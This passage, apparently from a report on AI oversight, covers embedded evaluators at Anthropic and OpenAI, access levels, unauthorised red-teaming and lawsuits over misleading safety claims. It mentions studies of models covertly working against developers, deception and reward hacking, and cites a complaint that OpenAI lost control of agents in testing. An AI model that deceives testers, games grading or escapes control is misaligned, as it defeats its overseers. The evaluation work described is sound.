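METR was more cautious in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), its companion review of the August report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Part of the uncertainty comes from the baseline. METR's headline figure compares recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been a slow period for Anthropic. If so, double that rate would be less than double Anthropic's fastest earlier rate.

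A developer can also change its report in response to a review, which helps readers unless the change hides the original mistake. In May 2026, METR found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR published two reviews, one of the report as first received and one that accounted for Anthropic's planned changes, and recommended that people read the first.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

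In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started receiving this access and would publish its risk assessments. SecureBio and Accenture were also working as evaluators, and Anthropic was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

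Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing power or training, was commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators would see this information and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. Three weeks later, METR's assessment included the conclusions but omitted most of the best evidence.

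Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff, was too close to Anthropic and had no authority that Anthropic could not take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

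Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor over an unwelcome finding, while Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. But he wrote before METR published its findings on the August report. Those findings corrected the public record on a question that Anthropic's own policy treats as important. METR can therefore inform people outside the company, within limits that Anthropic sets, even though it cannot make the company do anything.

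### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The initial work focuses on how models behave during training and inside the company. OpenAI said that, depending on the project, the assessors could see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unreleased versions of models.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. It will assess four claims: that training did not encourage such behaviour, that strong tests do not provoke it, that it has not happened during internal use, and that the model's reasoning would reveal it. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to study whether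 OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits the way it is graded instead of doing the task.

METR's first project at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run and sample the model at different stages. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second METR project on the company's monitoring.

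Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. It will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Buyers of AI systems should probably treat Goodfire's findings as engineering help rather than independent evaluation.

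The table compares METR's completed assessment at Anthropic with the two OpenAI projects whose publication terms the evaluators have described most fully.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | How much AI speeds up research | Whether models could covertly work against developers | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect bad behaviour |
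| Length | 11 weeks | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal data, a private risk report and staff | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, and transcripts of past runs |
| What the developer can redact | Anything not public | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
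| What the evaluator can say about redactions | Whether there were any, and whether findings depended on them | How they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

METR takes no fee for assessing Anthropic, and Transluce takes none for assessing OpenAI, but both use free computing from the company they assess. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. If the cooling-off periods are long enough, they could address the job moves that AEF-1's checklist misses.

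#### Findings about unreleased models

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says it can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the model's raw reasoning, but cannot publish any results about such models. This restriction may matter more than redaction. If the model tried to deceive its testers, Transluce could tell OpenAI but not the public.

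OpenAI has a fair reason to keep an unannounced product secret, but the restriction also covers the stage at which Apollo thinks some of the worst dangers arise. Studying that stage is the main reason to work inside a company. OpenAI could reduce the problem by lifting the restriction once it releases the model or decides not to. Buyers would then get the finding late, but before or soon after they could use the product.

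Transluce must give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one group outside OpenAI's management will read what the public cannot. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can raise the matter with its contact at the company, then with executives, and finally with this committee. However, Transluce's own conflict policy treats the foundation as part of OpenAI, so its final appeal is to a body it does not regard as independent.

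OpenAI also approves which Transluce employees take part. It may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are sensible grounds, but a company could still use a loosely worded veto to exclude its harshest critics. Transluce has promised to report which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined, and it could usefully also report which employees OpenAI approved or declined.

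#### What employees can tell evaluators

Apollo can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. NPR reported that if anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation. So an engineer who wanted to raise a concern privately would have to reveal it to OpenAI first, and many would presumably keep quiet.

Apollo also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an approved engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence, such as the system's logs. The rule keeps gossip and honest mistakes out of the report. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but a buyer would learn very little from reading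 that "OpenAI declined to confirm one statement about monitoring".

A better rule might let Apollo publish a statement when two employees independently confirm it. That would filter out most gossip without letting the company make the final decision.

### Altman's pledge and the case for a pilot

On 12 September, after details of the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed the field, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. The November agreements do not provide it, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

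Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She compared their position to being an "employee" who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues. She thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what an evaluator has overlooked. Evaluators could also learn things from messages that they wouldn't learn from interviews, because people wrote the messages without an evaluator in mind.

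OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

There are good arguments for starting small. A company's internal messages contain customers' data, personal matters and trade secrets, and it would be reckless to open them to four organisations before testing the security arrangements. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, but he is glad that it voluntarily chose credible partners for valuable work. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access.

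But Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI described the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's September pledge. That makes it easier for the company to expand access no further. A pilot is more convincing when the company says in advance what would lead it to expand access, and by when.

According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo said on or before 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which could leave Apollo unable to tell whether models might act against their users or whether safeguards would detect it. If that happens, Apollo should report "insufficient evidence", the finding that Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to be able to give. OpenAI could not then fairly cite the pilot as proof that its models are loyal. Apollo can at least explain why the evidence is insufficient,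 because it insisted on the right to describe the conditions and limits of its work.

### Levels of access

"Employee-like access" and the "appropriate access" that the EU's code of practice calls for can both be interpreted in many ways. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a January 2026 proposal by Jacob Charnock and colleagues, tries to make such phrases more precise. It separates what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells the evaluator about it, and how much time the evaluator has.

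It uses these to define three levels. At AL1, evaluators get minimal information and "black-box" access, which means they send messages and read the answers. At AL2, they get substantial information and "grey-box" access, which reveals some of what lies behind the answers. At AL3, they get comprehensive information about the model and "white-box" access to its internal workings. These levels describe what an evaluator can see, while the AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in the same month describe how far readers can trust an audit.

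More access mainly reduces false negatives, where an evaluator fails to find a danger that exists. Suppose a model can help with a cyberattack but refuses when asked in the ordinary way. An evaluator at AL1 might record that the model cannot do it. An evaluator who could retrain the model to stop refusing would find the ability, which a skilled criminal might eventually unlock. More access also increases the risk that the model or its secrets leak, and creates more work for the company's staff. Charnock and colleagues think technical safeguards and practices from other industries could probably contain these problems.

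A single level may not show that an evaluator had much more of one aspect of access than another. In the autumn, METR received extensive information from Anthropic but had no access to the unreleased models. In its separate evaluation of Mythos 5.1, it tested the model itself, but for only ten business days. A buyer would learn more if evaluators reported the three aspects separately, in a line such as "no model access, extensive internal records, eleven weeks". The levels also don't cover the right to publish. An evaluator with AL3 access and a contract that lets the developer remove anything could be less useful to buyers than one with AL1 access and no contract.

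### Testing without permission

Anyone with an account can test a product already on sale, and nobody can redact the results. But the terms of service typically forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards. If a tester tries, the developer may suspend the account or, in theory, sue. Even the federal investigators who covertly tested four chatbots for Congress this year had some of their accounts suspended.

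*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, argued that these rules discourage useful research. Some researchers feared losing their accounts or facing legal action if they tested models or published what they found. Several developers ran access programmes for researchers, but a company that chooses who may study it can exclude those most likely to criticise it.

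Suspensions can also distort the results of researchers who go ahead with testing. Suppose a researcher plans 200 attacks on the bank's assistant, and the developer closes the account after 30, by which point three have worked. The measured attack success rate is 10%, but it covers only the attacks the researcher tried first. If the most effective attacks are also the most likely to trigger a suspension, published studies will contain too few of them, and the product will look safer than it is. Suspension is also a safeguard, because it would stop a criminal, at least until they opened another account.

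Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, developers would promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, developers would not suspend those people's accounts, or would restore them after a fair appeal. A researcher and a criminal may send the same messages, so Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent bodies such as universities could vouch for researchers. If the developer cannot see which researchers have been vouched for until the testing is over, it cannot give them a better-behaved version of the product.

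Public law gives testers only partial protection. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting AI safety research from the ban on breaking digital locks, largely because it thought the researchers' problems came from the platforms' own rules, not copyright law. The EU's code goes further by having developers that sign it promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators they give access to after release, provided the evaluators behave responsibly. A tester who simply opens an account may not get the same protection.

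A later proposal by many of the same researchers, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), focused on what happens after someone finds a flaw. It called for standard flaw reports, wider disclosure programmes at AI companies and a shared system for passing reports on. An attack that works on one model often works on others, so a tester who tells only OpenAI may leave Google's customers exposed. Developers would get time to fix the flaw first, but the tester would then decide what to publish.

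Business customers can also protect testing through their contracts. Some software licences forbid customers to publish benchmark results without the vendor's consent, a practice the database company Oracle became known for. Before the bank signs its AI contract, it should check for such a clause and ask instead for the right to let an outside firm attack the finished assistant. It should also ask for the right to share the results with other customers after the vendor has had, say, 30 days to fix what the firm found.

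## Whether misleading safety claims carry a cost

A vendor caught using a misleading safety score may lose a contract or two. Whether it faces further penalties depends mainly on advertising and consumer protection law, which covers AI as it does other products. Regulators have already used this law against small companies that published unsupported figures about their AI products. The much larger cases against OpenAI mostly concern general assurances of safety, and no American court appears to have ruled on a safety benchmark score.

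### What makes a claim deceptive

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main federal ban on deceptive business practices, and every state has a similar law. Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC presumes that safety claims are material, and it doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead. It also judges the overall impression a claim gives, so a literally true sentence can still be deceptive.

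A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A vendor that advertises a 2% attack success rate before testing it breaks this rule, even if a later test confirms the figure. How much evidence the company needs depends on the cost of testing, the harm a false claim could do, and what experts would consider adequate. If the advertisement cites evidence ("tests show"), the company must have at least the evidence described.

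Vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, usually escapes liability because nobody can prove it true or false, but a specific figure doesn't get this protection. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was by itself just an opinion.

Suppose Finch, the invented vendor from earlier, launches an assistant as "our safest model yet". A court might well treat this as puffery, since Finch doesn't say what it measured or how much the model improved. But the phrase is riskier than "our best model yet", because buyers may reasonably assume that Finch tested the new model against its old ones. If Finch's own system card showed that the new assistant leaked account details more often than the last one, a regulator could argue that the claim was false. Printing the phrase above a chart of test scores would also increase the risk.

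"0% attack success in independent testing" makes three factual claims: that a test took place, that no attack succeeded, and that someone independent ran it. Finch needs evidence for all three before it publishes. Even if all three are true, many buyers would probably conclude that attacks on the assistant don't work, which no test of a few hundred attempts can establish. Finch could reduce the risk of misleading them by stating the number and type of attacks and the version tested next to the figure. A footnote or a link to a system card might not be enough.

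The word "independent" causes a separate problem if Finch chose and paid the tester. The FTC tells advertisers to disclose any tie to an endorser that buyers wouldn't expect and that would affect how much they trust the endorsement. In 2020 it reached a $350,000 settlement with LendEDU, a website that had called its rankings of financial products objective while letting companies pay for their positions. An honest commissioned test is different from a paid ranking, but Finch should still say that it paid for the test. Anthropic disclosed that it had commissioned the test in which no attack on Claude Code's Auto Mode succeeded.

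### Cases over specific figures

Three earlier cases concerned measurable claims about AI products. Pieces Technologies settled one with the attorney general of Texas, and the FTC brought the other two.

| Company and product | Claim | Evidence against the claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces Technologies, summaries of hospital patients' records | Severe errors in fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries | Texas's investigation found the figures probably inaccurate | Settlement, September 2024, no fine |
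| IntelliVision, facial recognition | No gender or racial bias | US government tests found error rates that varied by sex and region of birth | Order, January 2025, no fine |
| Workado, a detector of AI-written text | 98% accuracy | Independent testing found 53% on general text | Order, August 2025, no fine |

Pieces denied wrongdoing. Its five-year settlement requires it to explain what any advertised accuracy measure means and how it calculated the number, or to hire an independent auditor to check the claim. To support a severe error rate of "fewer than 1 in 100,000", Pieces would have needed to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors.

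Workado's mistake is the one most likely to recur with safety scores. According to the FTC, the company trained its detector for academic writing but sold it for all kinds of text. A developer would be doing something similar if it tested an assistant with strict instructions, then advertised the result to customers who will write their own instructions.

None of the three companies paid a fine. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, although a company that later breaks an FTC order can owe up to $53,088 per violation at the 2025 rate. A vendor may therefore face little more than legal fees and some bad publicity for its first misleading figure.

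### The FTC since Workado

The FTC has continued to pursue false claims about AI products. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000. It had alleged that they deceived customers about "Active Listening", an AI-powered marketing service.

The FTC has also proposed a much broader idea of deception. In a draft policy statement in July, it warned that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's answers to comply with state AI laws such as Colorado's, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (Fentonmiller, 2026) explains the FTC's reasoning that consumers expect the most accurate answers possible because developers advertise their models as helpful, so a developer that secretly steers the answers elsewhere has misled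 them.

The FTC's proposal would treat vague praise as a factual promise, reading "helpful" as a claim about accuracy. If courts accepted that, "our safest model yet" would be much harder to defend as puffery. Fentonmiller objects that the proposal doesn't identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer, and that it ignores Supreme Court decisions on free speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also wants it withdrawn. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argued that the government should not make itself "the arbiter of truth" and that the agency should concentrate on protecting consumers.

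The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic looks more conventional. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency sent each company a civil subpoena more than 50 pages long on 14 October. It asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, and for marketing materials. An investigator would need these records to compare what a company told customers with what it knew. A source told Curi that the FTC would later send demands to "third party AI organizations" as well. If those include evaluators, the FTC could learn what a developer asked them to leave out. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, the investigation began in the summer, and an FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas but declined to say more.

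### The eight states' suits against OpenAI

The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on the same day, each in a court in their own state. The suits share lawyers and long identical passages. Their main charge is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe without good grounds, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

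Some of the statements at issue are general, such as the claim that ChatGPT is trustworthy and reliable. Others are easier to check, such as the age ratings of 12+ and 13+ that OpenAI gave its app, and its pledge to devote a larger share of its computing power to safety research, which the states say it did not keep. The states contrast these statements with reports that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide, reinforced delusions, given dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence.

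Arizona's complaint shows how the legal theory works. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*, divides it into five counts:

1. OpenAI made false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers, human oversight and its app store ratings.
2. It hid design features that make users dependent, such as flattery and human-like behaviour.
3. It unfairly sold an addictive and dangerous product without adequate testing or age checks.
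4. It unfairly offered unlicensed and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice.
5. It failed to secure the environments in which it tested AI agents, and hid the resulting hacking incidents from consumers.

The second and fifth counts could matter most for safety scores because they treat omission as deception. A developer that publishes four good results and withholds six bad ones has said nothing false, but a state could argue that the omission misled buyers.

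OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It also said that ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, and that users under 18 need a parent's permission (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). In a fuller statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the company called its age-specific protections "industry-leading" and added that "no system can be perfect". This response defends the product more than the company's statements about it. In court, OpenAI will probably argue that words like "safe" and "reliable" are too general to be factual promises, but the age ratings will be harder to explain that way.

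The cases are at an early stage, and no court has decided whether OpenAI deceived anyone. The attorneys general filed separately because they want local juries to hear the cases, according to Zweifel-Keegan. Arkansas is asking for $10,000 per violation, or $20,000 if the victim was elderly or disabled. It has also asked the court to halt tests of OpenAI's most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that the safeguards work (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). If the court agreed, OpenAI could not end those monitors' access after an unwelcome finding, whereas it can end the access of evaluators it invites in.

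Florida sued OpenAI in June, and Texas sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in late October, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

### California's suit

California's suit of 16 November, best known for its account of the attack on Hugging Face, also alleges misleading statements. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI repeatedly gave assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments they could not escape. It says these assurances "were misleading to both OpenAI's customers and the public", alleging that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite signs that its safeguards were too weak.

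These claims concern how OpenAI runs its tests rather than the scores, but a buyer who reads a system card relies on both. If a developer overstates how closely it watches its models, the buyer can infer very little from an absence of reported incidents. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

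California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total may be significant even for a company of OpenAI's size, because courts can count a very large number of violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was $1,250 per violation, so the court must have accepted around 240,000 violations.

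### SB 53 and statements about catastrophic risk

California also has a law specifically about AI developers' safety statements, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It forbids a developer of frontier models to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or how it manages that risk. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can enforce.

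The rule is much narrower than its wording might suggest. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving dangers such as biological weapons or a model that escapes control. A false claim that jailbreaks never get a model to help with nerve gas could therefore break the law, but a false claim that fraudsters never get account details out of a bank's assistant would not. The law also counts a model as frontier only if it was trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, regardless of how dangerous it is.

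A statement does not break the rule if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. This protects a developer whose careful test missed something. It may also protect a developer that chose an easy test other companies also used, at least until standards improve.

The opening page of California's complaint against OpenAI cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. The attorney general may prefer these older laws because they cover customers' losses as well as catastrophes, and courts have been interpreting them for decades.

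### Safety statements in a share prospectus

A company selling shares to the public faces stricter liability. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the registration document misstates an important fact or misleads by leaving one out, and they don't have to prove the company lied. Suppose investors buy 10 million shares at $100, and the price falls to $70 when a false safety claim in the document comes to light. They could claim up to $300 million, unless the company shows something else caused the fall. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they investigated properly, so several sets of lawyers have a reason to check every safety claim.

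Anthropic told investors in its filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for accelerated progress, which Cotra thought it had already met. If she was right, an investor could argue that the filing described something that had already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders pursue a similar claim against Alphabet, Google's parent company, over risk warnings that omitted a security flaw the company already knew about.

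The claim against Anthropic would probably fail. METR's team was less sure than Cotra, and courts treat a judgement like this as an opinion, which is misleading only if the company didn't believe it or left out facts that seriously undercut it. The investor would also need to have lost money, and news that Anthropic's models were improving faster than expected might well have raised the share price.

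Because of that last point, securities law can do only so much for safety. It works when the truth makes a company less valuable, for example when customers leave because a safeguard failed, but it does little about a danger that also makes the company's products more attractive.

### Suits by rivals and rules on comparisons

A developer's rivals are well placed to spot a bad comparison, because they have the staff to rerun it and they lose sales if it is wrong. The Lanham Act, a federal trademark and advertising law, lets rivals, but not ordinary customers, sue over false or misleading advertising. If a developer advertises that tests prove something, a rival can win by showing that the tests don't prove it, without having to show that its own product is just as good.

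OpenAI could have argued that Anthropic's comparison of Auto Mode with Codex was misleading, but Anthropic had been fairly open about how the test worked. OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid legal scrutiny of its own launch charts. Rivals that all use flattering comparisons have little reason to start suing each other.

An EU directive allows advertisers to compare themselves with a competitor only if the comparison is not misleading and objectively compares features that are "material, relevant, verifiable and representative". Authorities can demand evidence and treat the claim as inaccurate if the advertiser doesn't supply enough. The EU's highest court held in 2006, in a dispute between the supermarkets Lidl and Colruyt, that the advertiser must also tell people where they can check the details.

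That is difficult for a safety score based on secret test items. Letting a second evaluator check the items in confidence might satisfy the rule, but no court seems to have decided this.

Britain has similar rules. Its Advertising Standards Authority expects companies to hold documentary evidence before they publish an objective claim. The authority can have an advertisement withdrawn but can't issue fines. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for misleading consumers. The bank from earlier is not a consumer, so it would have to rely on its contract or on separate regulations that protect businesses from misleading advertising.

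### Whether the threat deters anyone

Some of the earlier cases depended on outside measurements. The FTC could contradict IntelliVision's claims with government tests and Workado's with independent ones. It would be much harder to catch a vendor that tested 27 versions of an assistant and published only the highest score, because no outside test would reveal the other 26. An investigator could learn about them through a subpoena or from an employee willing to talk. But subpoenas have limits. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages.

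Cases also take far longer than a model stays on sale. Dozens of states sued Meta over children's safety in 2023, and Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement in August 2026. In California's case against Johnson & Johnson, the appeals court ruled six years after the state sued. A developer that replaces its models every few months will have sold several generations by the time a case like these ends. A large enough penalty can still deter misleading claims, but an order to correct the advertisement will come too late to help most buyers.

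Whether the risk of exposure deters a vendor depends heavily on the size of the penalty. In the example of Finch and Marlow, exposure cost a vendor $12 million. If it costs C million dollars instead, working on real safety pays better when 8q + Cp > 6, where q is the chance that safety work wins the ranking and p is the chance of exposure. When q is 0.5, this requires p to be above 2/C. A first FTC order that cost Finch $1 million in legal fees would not deter it even if exposure were certain. A $200 million penalty would deter it if the chance of exposure were above 1%.

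Companies may face the biggest penalties for their broadest assurances, because those reach millions of consumers. A misleading attack success rate that only a few hundred corporate buyers read could result in far fewer violations.

#### Whether liability leads companies to publish less

A developer can avoid most liability for its safety scores by not publishing any, and there is some reason to worry that lawsuits will encourage this. The states' suits cite OpenAI's own disclosures about the Hugging Face attack. When announcing her suit, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, also quoted Altman's remark to Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" for the benefits of the technology (Opsahl 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). A cautious lawyer would advise other chief executives to be less frank. OpenAI said after the suits that it would continue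 to share details of such incidents, and it is too soon to tell whether developers in general are disclosing less.

Evidence is mixed on how shareholder lawsuits affect what companies disclose. *Shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) found that companies disclosed less after shareholders sued them. But *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (Houston, Lin and colleagues, 2019) used changes in the law to compare companies facing different risks of being sued, and found that companies published more earnings forecasts when the risk rose. Both results are plausible, since a company that has just been sued may become cautious, while one that fears a suit can reduce the possible damages by admitting bad news early.

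The second effect is probably weaker for AI safety scores. A listed company must report its results anyway, so it may as well disclose bad news early. A developer that finds a high attack success rate can often keep it private forever. Liability for misleading claims is therefore more likely to improve what buyers read if developers also have to publish certain results. For catastrophic risks, SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to say how far outside evaluators were involved. No comparable legal rule requires a vendor to tell the bank how often its assistant gives away account details, so the bank has to ask for that figure in its contract.
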